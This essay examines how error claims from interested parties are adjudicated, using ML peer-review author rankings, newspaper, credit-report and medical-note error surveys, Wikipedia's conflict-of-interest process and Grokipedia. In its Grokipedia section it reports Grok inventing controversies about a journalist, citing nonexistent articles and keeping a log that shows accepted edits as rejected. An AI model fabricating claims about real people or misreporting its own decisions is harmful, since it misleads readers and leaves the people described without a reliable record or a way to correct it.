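Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had at least one author who ranked the paper first among their own submissions. Only 14 had the highest review scores among an author's submissions.

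These averages depend heavily on a few very successful papers. The median accepted paper had 8 citations if its author had ranked it first and 6 if its author had ranked it last. For rejected papers, the medians were 3 and 2. The most-cited paper had 979 citations. Its authors had ranked it first, but reviewers gave it a 5, a lower score than the same authors' other submissions received. With 280 authors in the comparison of accepted papers, that paper accounts for at least 3.5 of the 27.4 citations in the first row and at least 3.5 of the 17.6 in the second. Without it, the gap between best and worst would be about 10 citations by authors' rankings and about 11 by review scores.

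Among accepted papers, the authors' lead over the reviewers depends on one paper. That paper was worth finding, but a single case can't show that authors are generally better at this. Their lead among rejected papers is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on that paper and because review scores predicted almost nothing in that group.

Authors may also have helped make their predictions come true. Su and his co-authors found the same pattern after excluding citations by a paper's own authors, and favourite papers had appeared online only four days earlier on average. They also argue that publicity at the conference can't be responsible, because favourites were already ahead in the first two months after it opened, too soon for most citations prompted by the conference to have appeared. But more than half of the papers were online before their authors had seen the reviews, so an author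 could have spent months giving talks about a favourite by the time of the conference.

Weijie Su is an author of both studies. He was also Integrity Chair of ICML 2026 and is a program chair of the 2027 conference, according to Huang, Mairal and colleagues in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*. That makes him an interested party in evaluating his own method. The published tables are detailed enough for readers to see how much depends on one paper, which is more than many interested parties offer. A replication by a team with no connection to the method would still be valuable.

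### Rankings that count

The authors in 2023 knew that their rankings would not affect any decision. In a survey, 59.4% said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it did. About 40% did not say so, even though a reassuring answer would have had no consequences for them.

Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, worry, as others do, that authors could learn to game the method over several years. They also object that authors with a single submission can't take part. In their rejoinder, Su and colleagues say that 77% of the papers in 2023 had at least one author with several submissions, although only 24% of authors had several.

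Wang and Shi suggest using reviewers' rankings of the papers they have read. In their simulated conference, this reduced the typical error of the average score from 0.85 to 0.75, while authors' rankings reduced it to 0.79, even though the simulated authors were perfectly informed and honest. Using both reduced it to 0.71. The simulation assumes that many reviewers are consistently harsh or lenient, which rankings help to correct. When Wang and Shi removed that assumption, reviewers' rankings made the scores slightly less accurate, while authors' rankings still improved them. Still, the results suggest that a conference could get much of the benefit of rankings from people without a stake.

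Whether authors have reason to rank their papers honestly depends on how the conference uses the rankings. Wen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, estimated from past conferences how a paper's chances of acceptance and of a best paper award rise with its score. The chance of an award rises faster as the score increases, which satisfies the condition under which honesty is in authors' interest. The chance of acceptance levels off once a paper is safely above the threshold, so the condition fails for the decision most authors care about most.

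ICML 2026 used rankings for something less consequential than either. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, describe them as a way to "flag papers that may need more attention". Su and Su explain that authors could choose to rank their submissions after the deadline, and the organisers compared the adjusted scores with the reviewers' scores. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews, learned roughly how large each paper's discrepancy was but not its direction. They could then recruit another reviewer, re-examine the reviews themselves or do nothing.

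Under this design, a false ranking carries a risk for the author that a false complaint on an ordinary form doesn't, because raising one paper means lowering another. In the earlier example with scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, an author who falsely ranks the third paper above the second creates a discrepancy of 1.5 points for both. The weak paper may get a second look, but so may the strong one, and the area chair doesn't know which of them the author was trying to help. Some authors might take that risk, since a paper with a 7 will probably survive a second look.

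In their May 2026 rejoinder, Su and colleagues mention a randomised experiment under way at that year's conference and expect to report on it later in 2026. They do not appear to have published results by early December. The experiment examines how the length of an author's ranking affects the outcome, so it may not measure how many authors ranked dishonestly once the rankings counted.

An AI developer could borrow the idea of hiding the direction of a disagreement. If Corrie disputes its founding year, the developer could tell the adjudicator only that someone has questioned the date. The adjudicator would then have to look it up without knowing which answer the firm wants. This would work for dates, figures and quotations, but not for the line about customer service, because any adjudicator could guess which way Corrie wants that changed.

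## Surveys in which people check records about themselves

Newspapers, credit bureaus and hospitals write about people who can tell whether what is written is true, and researchers have asked those people to look for errors. They reported errors in about half of newspaper stories. About a quarter of borrowers who checked their credit files thought something was wrong, as did about a fifth of patients who read their medical notes. How many of these claims were accepted depended heavily on who judged them. Reporters rejected most complaints about their stories, while credit bureaus changed something for most people who complained. In the largest surveys of newspapers and medical notes, nobody judged the claims.

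### Newspaper stories

Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota started the newspaper surveys in 1936. He mailed 1,000 news items from three Minneapolis dailies to people named in them and asked what was wrong. The replies covered 591 items, and the people named reported at least one error in 46% of them. Jonathan Stray reprints the results of eight such surveys up to 2005, with error rates from 41% to 61%.

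Charnley asked about facts such as names, ages, dates and quotations. In 1967 Fred Berry added complaints about omission and emphasis. Researchers have since separated "objective" errors, which are roughly matters of fact, from "subjective" errors, which are roughly matters of judgement. Misquotation fits neither class well, because a recording can show what somebody said, but people who complain of a misquote often mean that the words don't convey their point.

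Scott Maier's 2005 survey is the largest. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers were sent to people quoted in them, whom journalists call sources, and 3,287 were returned, a response rate of 68%. The sources found factual errors in 48% of the returned stories and subjective errors in 46.5%. Maier's combined figure, which Stray quotes, is 61%. These error rates describe only the returned stories, though some accounts apply such rates to all 4,800.

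The most common complaint was that essential information was missing (28% of stories), followed by distorted quotes and misquotes (21% each). Most errors seemed minor to the people who reported them, with an average severity of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Sources blamed the reporter's lack of understanding in 26% of flawed stories and wrong information they had supplied themselves in only 0.9%. The second figure is hard to believe. Porlezza and his co-authors mention a German study of how press agencies used press releases, in which most of the factual errors were already in the releases. Corrie's staff might also report an AI system's wrong figure without noticing that it came from an old page on the firm's own website.

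Nobody checked whether the errors that sources reported in Maier's survey were real. In a 2009 Irish study, researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29 (54%). This rough comparison suggests that the rates sources report are at least plausible. But similar rates can come from different errors, as when Corrie's flag rate happened to be close to the assistant's true error rate. In 1979, other researchers proposed comparing stories with official records instead of asking sources. This gives a firmer answer where a record exists, but official records don't cover most of what a news story reports.

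### Reporters as judges

Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, asked reporters to respond to sources' complaints about their stories. Over four weeks in 1980, nearly every bylined local story in the San Jose Mercury and the San Jose News was sent to its main source with a questionnaire. Sources returned 270 stories, 54% of the total, and reported errors in 47% of them. They listed 246 errors, 63% of them subjective. Excluding headlines, which reporters usually don't write, left 200 claims, and 47 reporters responded to the claims about their own work.

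The reporters disputed 78% of the claims.

| Claims | Number | Conceded by the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Objective errors | 84 | 46% |
| Subjective errors | 116 | 5% |
| Reporter aged 35 or under | 109 | 14% |
| Reporter over 35 | 91 | 40% |
| Reporter with under 10 years' experience | 89 | 16% |
| Reporter with 10 or more years' experience | 111 | 33% |

Tillinghast counted misquotes as subjective, after finding that most of these complaints concerned judgement, so the 5% includes them.

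A reporter has a stake in denying mistakes, so a concession is much better evidence than a denial. If every concession is right and we disregard the denials, between 46% and 100% of the objective claims were correct. For subjective claims the range is 5% to 100%, which is almost uninformative.

The age gap suggests that some of the denials were wrong. Tillinghast argues that if the sources were simply mistaken, all groups of reporters should have disputed their claims at about the same rate. If the claims against older and younger reporters were equally sound, and the older ones conceded only real errors, then at least 40% of the claims were right and the younger reporters wrongly rejected at least 26 out of every 100. But the older reporters may have covered different stories or been more willing to accept claims they doubted. Reporters who had worked for only one or two papers conceded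 47% of claims, compared with 16% for those who had worked for more, and the reason isn't obvious.

Sources most often blamed reporters' haste. Reporters were asked about 44 of the sources' claims that they disputed. In about 60% of cases they said the source was too involved to see the matter clearly, and in just under 40% they said the source might have a pet project to promote. Journalists have since taken the sources' role by grading AI assistants' accounts of the journalists' own reporting.

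### Claims about oneself and claims about the world

In a companion paper, *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies*, Tillinghast prints individual complaints, including 18 about objective errors. There is a striking split between those that dispute information about the source and those that dispute information the source provided.

| Disputed information | Conceded | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
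| About the source or supplied by the source | 10 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 5 |

The conceded errors include the name Amir printed as "Arim" and a loss of $2.5 million printed as $250,000. The only disputed claim in the first row came from a strike spokesman who objected to being called the chief negotiator, though the reporter thought that was his role in practice.

Eighteen complaints are a small set, and Tillinghast used only those where the source had explained the error and the reporter had replied. A reporter's concession is also an imperfect sign of error, since one concerned the title "Ms.", which the source hated. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if people have privileged knowledge about themselves. Sources were persuasive about their own names, jobs and statements, but much less so about other facts, such as the number of shotguns the police were looking for.

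Some of the disputed numbers had changed after the reporter collected them, such as a winning margin of 318 votes that later became 480. The same problem arises when an AI answer gives last year's price. Corrie is right that the price is now wrong, but the developer can reply that it was once right, so an adjudicator needs a rule about dates to settle the dispute.

The complaints about judgement are harder to sort. A judge who had blocked a city's ban on fireworks agreed that the story was accurate and the quotes correct, but thought it made the judge look indifferent to the risk of fire. The judge had ruled only on the legal issues presented, and got angry letters and calls because the story hadn't explained this. The complaint was reasonable and included a fact that could be checked. In another case, a school principal's supporter objected to a report that the principal had asked for a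 transfer, and said the school board had forced it. The principal later read a story with the same information and raised no objection, which suggests that people who speak for a subject can be more easily offended than the subject is.

Reporters rejected all five complaints about paraphrasing in the paper. One came from a college newspaper's adviser, who had talked about beer and wine advertisements but was paraphrased as saying "liquor". The reporter put all three "in the same alcoholic bag". Reporters more readily admitted leaving out a qualification in an expert's statement. A fire captain had said that bottle rockets were the main cause of fires started by illegal fireworks, but the reporter wrote that they were the main cause of all fires in the area.

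### Errors that nobody reports

All these surveys asked people to look for errors, but people seldom report errors unprompted. According to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007), sources had told the newspaper about an error in only about 11% of the stories where they found one. Slate adds that 130 sources in this study, also by Maier, said they had asked for a correction, and that their requests led to four corrections.

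Maier took the sources' word for what was an error, so some refusals may have been justified. For AI developers, the low rate of reporting matters more than the refusals. If AI answers resembled newspaper stories, a developer that counted only incoming complaints would hear about roughly one flawed answer in nine, and probably fewer, since many subjects never see the answers. Porlezza and his co-authors cite earlier work that attributes sources' silence about misquotes to apathy, anxiety and weighing whether a complaint is worthwhile. These deter firms with a press office less than private individuals, so the answers complained about would not be a random sample of the flawed ones.

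### Credit reports

American credit bureaus keep files on people's debts and payments, which lenders use to decide whom to lend to and at what rate. Maneesha Mithal of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, described its 2012 study of these files in testimony to the Senate the following year:

1. The researchers recruited 1,001 randomly selected consumers, who went through 2,968 reports from the three national bureaus. A trained assistant helped each of them look for errors that could affect their credit.
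2. 262 people, or 26%, thought they had found one and filed a dispute with at least one bureau.
3. The researchers then obtained the reports again. For 206 people, something had changed. That is 21% of all participants and 79% of those who filed a dispute.
4. For 129 people, or 13% of all participants, the credit score changed as well.

Most score changes were small. According to the FTC, about one participant in 20 had a change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 had a change of more than 100. But 5% of participants moved to a lower risk tier, which would probably make borrowing cheaper.

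The 79% and the 22% of claims that Tillinghast's reporters conceded measure different things. The reporters answered each claim separately, whereas the FTC counted people, so a consumer who disputed four entries and got one changed would count as a success. The consumers also had trained help and were asked about balances and late payments, which are matters of fact. Even on matters of fact, though, the reporters conceded fewer than half of the claims.

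Much of the remaining difference may come from what happens when the other side does nothing. A bureau forwards a dispute to the lender or debt collector that supplied the entry, according to a 2006 report to Congress by the FTC and Federal Reserve Board. That company is judging its own work, just as the reporters were. But under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the bureau must delete an entry it cannot verify, normally within 30 days, so a lender that ignores a dispute loses it, whereas a story stays uncorrected if the reporter ignores a complaint.

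This rule helps people who have no paperwork, such as a borrower who can't prove that a debt was never theirs. It also gives people a reason to dispute true entries. Someone who missed three payments can deny it and hope the lender doesn't answer, and some credit-repair firms dispute clients' negative entries indiscriminately for this reason. The Act lets bureaus dismiss frivolous disputes, but a false dispute about one late payment looks much like an honest one.

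The FTC's researchers treated any change to a report as confirmation of the error, so their results can't reveal how many true entries disappeared. Suppose each person disputed one entry, the bureaus changed every entry that was really wrong, and they also changed a share m of the true entries that people disputed. If r is the share of disputes that were right, then

r + (1 − r)m = 0.79.

| True entries changed anyway (m) | Disputes that were right (r) |
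|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 58% |

If lenders also rejected some valid disputes, r would be higher than this. Score changes don't help distinguish these cases, because deleting a true missed payment can raise a score too.

I expect few deliberate false disputes in a study where consumers worked with a trained assistant, and more among people about to apply for a mortgage. Borrowers also have no more reason to report a debt missing from their file than Corrie has to report a flattering error. Mithal's testimony gives no figures for such errors, though a lender would want to know about them.

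### Medical notes

Patients who read their own medical notes mostly want them to be right, because a wrong note can lead to the wrong treatment. In 2017, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues invited 136,815 patients of three American health systems to answer a survey, and 21.7% did (*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, 2020). Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note and answered the questions about errors, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had found a mistake. About 42% of those called the worst mistake they found somewhat or very serious.

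The survey asked patients whether they had ever found a mistake, and about half of them had read four or more notes, so the 21.1% is not an error rate for notes. The share who reported a mistake also varied a lot between groups.

| Patients who had read their notes | Found a mistake |
|---|---|
| Read one note | 9.9% |
| Read four or more | 27.0% |
| High school education or less | 12.0% |
| Master's or doctoral degree | 25.6% |
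| Don't work in health care | 19.4% |
| Work in health care | 30.9% |

Doctors probably don't write worse notes about people with doctorates, so the differences suggest that many patients miss errors. If health workers' own records are no worse than other patients', and their claims of error are no less accurate, then among other patients whose notes had an error that a health worker would have caught, more than a third missed it. Health workers may also report more errors because they read more notes or object to smaller things. Most patients (80.5%) felt confident or very confident that they could find mistakes.

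Bell and her co-authors sorted 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The largest groups concerned diagnoses (27.5%), medical history (23.9%) and medications or allergies (14.0%). In 23 cases, patients found somebody else's information in their notes, and 12 cases involved a mix-up of left and right. Many of these mistakes could be settled by checking other documents. For example, one patient's physician had read only a summary that listed two cancerous lymph nodes. The patient noticed that the full pathology report listed three, which changed the treatment options.

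Nobody checked the patients' claims against the records, and some claims couldn't have been checked that way because the only written evidence was the note in dispute. Patients said, for example, that notes recorded examinations that never took place and warnings about risks that nobody had given. Bell and her colleagues cite another study, which compared doctors' notes with audio recordings of visits by people posing as patients. Some findings in those notes had no basis in the visit. This makes the patients' accounts more credible as a group but doesn't confirm any one of them.

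Patients also have reputations to protect. One complained that the record still mentioned social drinking after six years of sobriety, and another that it listed appointments as missed when the clinic had cancelled them. Both may well be right, but a patient who still drank or had skipped the appointments would have reason to make the same complaint. Patients have no comparable motive to claim falsely that the surgeon should operate on the other eye.

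Patients use the same channels to report errors and to complain about their care. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* analyses 1,655 comments that patients attached to their records. About 36% concerned errors, missing information or disagreements, and 24% contained complaints about things like rudeness or delays. Patients who wrote that something in the note never happened tended to complain as well. A clinic can quickly correct a note that names the wrong foot, but it can't handle an angry dispute about what a doctor said in the same way.

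In a Swedish national survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, half of the mental health patients said they had found an error, a higher share than among other patients, possibly because their notes contain more mistakes or more judgements about the person. About 42% of all respondents who had found an error or omission did nothing about it, though the reporting rate was still much higher than for the newspapers.

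### Notes drafted by AI

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Patients know what was said, but researchers have mostly asked other people to check the drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in 2024 and evaluated 356 of them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians likewise audited their own notes. These clinicians also know what was said, but they have their own stake in the results because the tool saves them work and they are responsible for the notes they sign. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, one of the largest patient surveys on these tools, found that most patients considered the tool helpful, but it included no question about whether the notes were accurate.

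*One note in three* (2026) used AI models both to allege errors and to judge the allegations. The audit covered 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written about 142 real or scripted consultations. AI models proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 were important enough to pursue. Two models from different families then tried to refute each of these, and 618 survived.

Changing only the instructions to the reviewer, with the same model and evidence, raised the share of confirmed errors from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the same strict instructions, one model family found errors in 54.8% of the sampled notes and the other in 27.8%. None of these reviewers was a patient or a physician with a reputation to defend. Different standards of proof alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the reporters' 22% and the credit bureaus' 79%, even if everyone was honest and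 the claims were equally good.

Recorded consultations would be a good way to test how well patients check AI-drafted notes. Researchers could give the draft to the patient and the physician separately, ask both to mark errors, and have a third person compare their marks with the recording. If that person also checked the parts nobody marked, researchers could measure both precision and recall. The recording would show what people said but not whether it was true, such as whether the patient is allergic to penicillin.

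### Claimed and upheld error rates

| Survey | Errors claimed | Who decided | Claims upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier's newspaper survey, in Porlezza and colleagues | 48% of stories (factual errors only) | Nobody | Unknown |
| Tillinghast | 47% of stories | The reporter | 22% of claims |
| FTC study, in Mithal | 26% of consumers | The bureau and the company that supplied the entry | 79% of consumers who filed a dispute |
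| Bell and colleagues | 21% of patients who had read notes | Nobody | Unknown |

People who didn't reply add more uncertainty. The factual error rate for all 4,800 stories in Maier's survey would be 33% if none of the unreturned stories had a factual error, and 65% if all of them did. For the Italian newspapers in Porlezza and colleagues' survey, where only 15% of sources replied, the same calculation gives 8% to 93%. Neither extreme is likely, but a source who spotted a mistake may be more willing to fill in a six-page questionnaire than one who was satisfied. In Bell and colleagues' survey, the patients who reported a mistake make up just 3.5% of those invited.

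A higher response rate would not remove the need for an adjudicator. Independent clinicians could check a random sample of 100 patient-reported mistakes against test results and other documents, and estimate the share that were real to within about ten percentage points. Some claims would remain undecided for lack of evidence. The clinicians should count those separately, because counting them as false would assume the note was right, and counting them as true would repeat the credit bureaus' rule.

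## Wikipedia: article subjects may report errors but should not decide on them

On Wikipedia, a complaint from an article's subject is supposed to go to someone with no connection to the subject, whereas a newspaper source has to persuade the reporter and a borrower's dispute goes back to the lender. Because almost anyone can edit almost any article, Wikipedia's process only works if subjects agree not to make the change themselves.

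### Rules for people with a stake

Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, as worded in April 2024, covers anyone who writes about themselves, their family, their clients or their employer. It also covers people who have political, religious or legal ties to a subject or who act for its competitor. Saying that someone has a conflict describes their situation and implies nothing about their honesty. The guideline's example is a judge married to one of the parties in a case. According to the guideline, people are sometimes unaware of how much a conflict has influenced them, which fits the negotiation experiments described earlier.

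Only some of the rules are strict:

- Anyone paid to edit must disclose who pays them, who the client is and any other relevant affiliation. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, requires this in its terms of use.
- People with a conflict should propose changes on the article's talk page, where editors discuss it in public. The guideline "strongly discourages" direct edits but doesn't forbid them. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales advocates a stricter "bright line", under which paid advocates never edit directly.
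- Paid editors must not act as reviewers of articles they have a stake in, and others with a conflict shouldn't.

In narrow exceptions, subjects may fix very obvious errors about themselves, and may remove defamation or a serious error that can't wait if they then alert other editors. Under a separate policy, editors must immediately delete unsourced or poorly sourced contentious claims about living people. That policy doesn't normally protect companies. If Wikipedia attributed the competitor's remark to Corrie's chief executive, the executive could have it removed at once, but the firm would be expected to ask for its founding year to be changed and wait.

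The exception for errors has to be narrow because a subject can easily see a dispute about wording as an error. In 2005 it emerged that Wales himself had changed Wikipedia's description of part of his former company's website from "soft-core pornography" to "adult content section", which he called a technical correction.

### One request, from proposal to decision

Suppose Wikipedia had an article on Corrie with three faults from the AI answer: the wrong founding year, the fine without the court ruling, and the harsh line about customer service. Under the guideline, a request would go roughly like this:

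1. An employee posts on the talk page, discloses that Corrie employs them, and adds a template that marks the post as a request from someone with a conflict of interest.
2. The employee lists the exact changes, with reasons and sources. They cite the company register for the date and a newspaper report for the ruling. They also want to delete the line about customer service, and should draw attention to this because it removes negative text.
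3. A volunteer checks those sources and then looks for others, since the guideline warns against relying on what a paid editor offers. The volunteer also has to ask whether anything important is missing. The search turns up the 2024 recall.
4. The volunteer corrects the date and adds both the ruling and the recall. The line about customer service turns out to come from a trade magazine, so the volunteer keeps it and names the magazine. Without a source, it would have to go.
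5. A note in the article's public history names the employee's account and links to the request.

The volunteer's own search matters most because it supplies what Corrie left out, as a competitor does in the disclosure models. But a firm that expects such a search may not ask for anything.

Corrie's employee is also paid a salary and can argue all week, while the volunteers who respond are unpaid. The guideline warns that some paid editors may use their talk-page posts to justify their fees. It therefore lets volunteers leave repetitive discussions, and nobody has to act on a request.

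### Why Philip Roth's word wasn't enough

In 2012 the novelist Philip Roth tried to correct Wikipedia's article on his book *The Human Stain*, which linked its main character to the literary critic Anatole Broyard. Roth knew better than anyone whom he had in mind, but a Wikipedia administrator told his representative that "we require secondary sources". That September, Roth published an open letter in The New Yorker explaining that the novel grew out of an incident in the life of his friend Melvin Tumin, a Princeton sociologist. Wikipedia's editors could cite the letter, and they added his account to the article.

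Many people found it absurd that a novelist needed a magazine's support for his account of his own intentions. Wikipedia's defenders replied that reviewers had compared the character with Broyard in print, so the article was reporting an existing interpretation of the book. Both were right, because Roth was the authority on what had inspired him but not on how critics had read the book. Deleting the comparison would have hidden part of the book's reception, while presenting it as the book's origin would have overruled Roth on something only he could know.

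Publication established that the claim came from Roth, which a volunteer can't confirm from a stranger's message. It also created a fixed record that other people could read and dispute. It didn't make his account any truer, since the same man was making the same claim. Wikipedia's sourcing rules accept subjects' published statements about themselves, as long as these aren't unduly self-serving and make no claims about other people, so the administrator's demand for secondary sources was stricter than necessary.

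An AI developer could use a similar rule for privileged knowledge. An assistant could report "Roth has said that Tumin inspired the novel" and cite the letter, without deciding whether Roth's memory is right. The drawback is that most people can't get a letter into The New Yorker, as Roth did, for an assistant to cite.

### An error its subject hadn't seen

In May 2005, an anonymous user posted a Wikipedia biography of John Seigenthaler, a journalist and the founding editorial director of USA Today, suggesting that he was involved in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Seigenthaler, who had worked for Robert Kennedy and was a pallbearer at his funeral, had strong reason to report the text, but it stayed up for about four months, until a friend came across it. Copies on two other reference sites lasted about three weeks longer. The author later said he had meant it as a joke on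 a colleague.

The case is sometimes described as a failure of anonymous editing, and Wikipedia responded by stopping unregistered users from creating articles. It also shows the limits of depending on subjects to report errors. Seigenthaler could have recognised the error and would have wanted it corrected, but for four months he didn't see the page. The problem is worse with AI answers, because subjects never see most of what chatbots tell other people about them.

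Seigenthaler also couldn't have produced a document proving that he had no part in an assassination. Under the policy on living people that Wikipedia adopted after the hoax, subjects don't have to disprove a claim, because whoever wants to keep it has to find a source for it. American credit bureaus must likewise delete entries they can't verify. Both rules remove some true claims along with the false ones.

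### Hidden stakes

Disclosure rules depend on people admitting to a stake. In 2012, Wikipedia's volunteers noticed activity suggesting that about 250 accounts were being used for paid editing. They traced the edits to the firm Wiki-PR, and Wikipedia banned the accounts. The Wikimedia Foundation's lawyers sent the firm a cease-and-desist letter, and in 2014 the foundation added the disclosure requirement to its terms of use.

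The new terms did not end the practice. In 2015, an investigation known as Orangemoody uncovered 381 accounts whose operators extorted money from businesses that wanted flattering articles. The operators charged for creating the articles and then for supposedly protecting them.

These cases include only people who got caught, so they can't show how common concealed editing is. The earlier formula for checking flags suggests why it is hard to stop. A banned user can open another account for free, so the penalty for getting caught may be small. If the penalty is a quarter of the gain from an undetected edit, volunteers would have to catch more than 80% of concealed edits to deter them. Bad publicity increases the penalty for a well-known company, but hardly for an anonymous contractor.

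Employees who disclose a stake in an article have to wait for a volunteer, who will search for unfavourable facts, while those who hide it can change the article in a minute. This gives employees a reason to hide their stake. An AI developer would create the same incentive if its complaint form were slow and its model were easy to influence. Some companies already try to influence chatbots' answers through what they publish.

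### What public relations staff report

DiStaso (2012), in *Measuring Public Relations Wikipedia Engagement*, surveyed people who look after companies' reputations. Five professional associations sent their members a link to an online questionnaire, which was open for a month. After dropping educators, students and people without relevant experience, DiStaso had 1,284 respondents.

Respondents were asked whether the Wikipedia article on their company or client currently contained factual errors. Of these, 406 said yes, 273 said no, 310 said they didn't know and 271 had no article. DiStaso left out the last two groups and reported that 60% of the articles familiar to respondents contained errors. A press release turned this into *Survey finds majority of Wikipedia articles about companies contain factual errors* (2012), and news sites around the world repeated the claim.

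In The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, Tony1 and Smallbones (2012) attacked the figure. Their article, *Spin doctors spin Jimmy's "bright line"*, pointed out that the figure falls to 41% if the "don't know" answers stay in the total. A commenter replied that 41% assumes none of the articles behind those answers had an error, and that assuming they all did gives 72%.

| Treatment of the 310 "don't know" answers | Share reporting an error |
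|---|---|
| None of their articles had an error | 41% |
| Left out | 60% |
| All of their articles had an error | 72% |

The commenter was right about the arithmetic, and 60% is a reasonable summary of what people familiar with their articles believed. But nobody checked the reported errors, which is a more serious problem and affects every row. Respondents didn't have to reread the article or identify the mistakes. Among those who reported errors, 27% ticked "criticisms" as one of the types and 21% ticked spelling. Some of the criticisms may have been factually wrong, but others may just have been unwelcome.

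The sample also probably leaned towards people with a grievance. Tilman Bayer of the Wikimedia Foundation told The Signpost that companies with a flawed article are more likely to pay someone to deal with it, and that those people are more likely to answer such a survey. Several respondents could also have worked for the same company, in which case 60% of respondents wouldn't mean 60% of articles.

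DiStaso repeated the survey in 2013 and got 59%, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *There's improvement but problems with Wikipedia's bright line rule continue*. That makes a fluke unlikely, but a second survey of the same profession would probably share the first one's biases.

Both sides of this argument had a stake. The journal that published the survey belongs to the Public Relations Society of America, and DiStaso co-chaired the society's research committee. The Signpost's writers were defending an encyclopedia they help to write. Readers can still settle much of the dispute because DiStaso published the raw counts. They can also check another of her findings, that 59% of respondents thought the rule should change. That total includes the 8% who wanted public relations staff to stay out of editing entirely. Only 51% wanted a looser rule, and 41% were content for all their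 edits to go through Wikipedia's volunteers, even though this was less convenient for them.

The survey is more informative about what happened to requests, because respondents described their own experience. Of 139 people who recalled their last talk-page request, 8 got a reply within minutes, 26 within hours, 56 within days and 16 within weeks. The other 33, or 24%, never got a reply. The Institute for Public Relations reports that replies came somewhat faster in 2013. These figures don't measure how many requests volunteers accepted, or how many they should have accepted. Talk pages are public, so a researcher could sample requests, record the decisions and check the disputed facts independently.

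Editing directly seemed to work better. Of 351 people who had done so, 32% said their edits always survived, and another 45% said at least half did. DiStaso suggests the edits may have been minor, or that volunteers didn't realise who had made them. Of those who had edited directly, 41% were unfamiliar with the rule, so much of the rule-breaking was probably innocent.

### Grokipedia, where an AI decides

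Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. It had 885,279 entries, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025). Many were close copies of Wikipedia's, and xAI's model Grok wrote or rewrote the others. Readers can't edit the entries, but they can select a passage and suggest a change, which Grok accepts or rejects. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model acting as the central reviewer and also explaining its decisions.

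The New York Times reporter Charlie Savage found that his Grokipedia entry had his basic biography right but included a section of invented controversies. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026), he explains that the section cited articles that don't exist and reversed real events. For example, Savage had criticised a National Review writer's account of a court case, and the writer had conceded the main error, but the entry said the National Review had criticised Savage.

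Savage is an interested party, but much of his complaint can be checked without trusting him. The footnote for the National Review story cited the piece in which the writer admitted the error. Another source, cited for his supposed bias towards the Obama administration, was about something else, and its author had written that he didn't think Savage was biased against the military. Savage was also pleased that Grok had left out a story from his teenage years that people like to bring up, and he didn't ask for it to be added.

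A Wikipedia editor who uses the pseudonym Virginia Belmont offered to request corrections for him. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) quotes Grok's replies to Belmont's two attempts.

| | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All the errors in Savage's blog post | One invented accusation |
| Evidence | The blog post | The blog post and a Justice Department press release |
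| Grok's view of the post | Self-published and possibly "motivated to counter criticisms" | "reliable as it originates from the subject" |
| Decision | Rejected | Passage deleted |

Savage was accused of quoting selectively from a plea agreement in a July 30, 2020 article. The press release showed that the agreement dated from August 19, so he couldn't have quoted from it in July.

Grok's two assessments of the same blog post are hard to reconcile, though its decisions are easier to defend. The first request was vague and relied only on the subject's word, and a Wikipedia volunteer might have declined it too. Belmont changed both the scope of the request and the evidence for it, so we can't tell from the experiment which change altered Grok's decision. Savage then made further requests himself and got most of the false claims fixed or deleted, although Grok rejected some of his proposals.

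Grok's larger fault was putting the burden of proof on Savage, who had to look for evidence that something never happened and succeeded with the plea agreement only because the invented story contained an impossible date. Under Wikipedia's policy on living people, an editor who opened the footnotes and found no support for the accusation would have had to delete it. Grok could have checked the footnotes the same way before asking anything of Savage.

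### How Grokipedia's decisions held up

The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, found that Grok accepted 70% of human suggestions and two thirds of its own (*Grok Is Now Editing Itself*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). Grok's median decision in the first few months took about three minutes, while many of DiStaso's respondents waited days.

In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages. The suggestions included spam, vandalism and attempts to slant entries. Before late April, Grok approved 76.5% of the suggestions labelled as factual updates. Neither analysis separates article subjects from other people or checks whether the accepted changes were true, so a high acceptance rate could mean that most suggestions were good or that Grok is easy to persuade.

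The rates may misstate Grok's decisions. After what appears to have been a mass rewrite on March 14, the public log began showing many accepted suggestions as rejected because the passages they concerned had moved. On the entry for the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits now appear as rejected, although their content seems to be in the article. A subject who relied on the log could conclude that a successful correction had failed.

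DiResta and Robertson found no decisions after late April, and 13,002 suggestions were waiting by August. Grokipedia's page on SpaceX still did not mention the company's June stock market launch, which several users had reported. At the end of September, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok had begun processing users' suggestions again. During those months, someone in Savage's position had no way to correct an entry. Wikipedia's volunteers can also be slow, but a subject may delete a serious falsehood without waiting for them.

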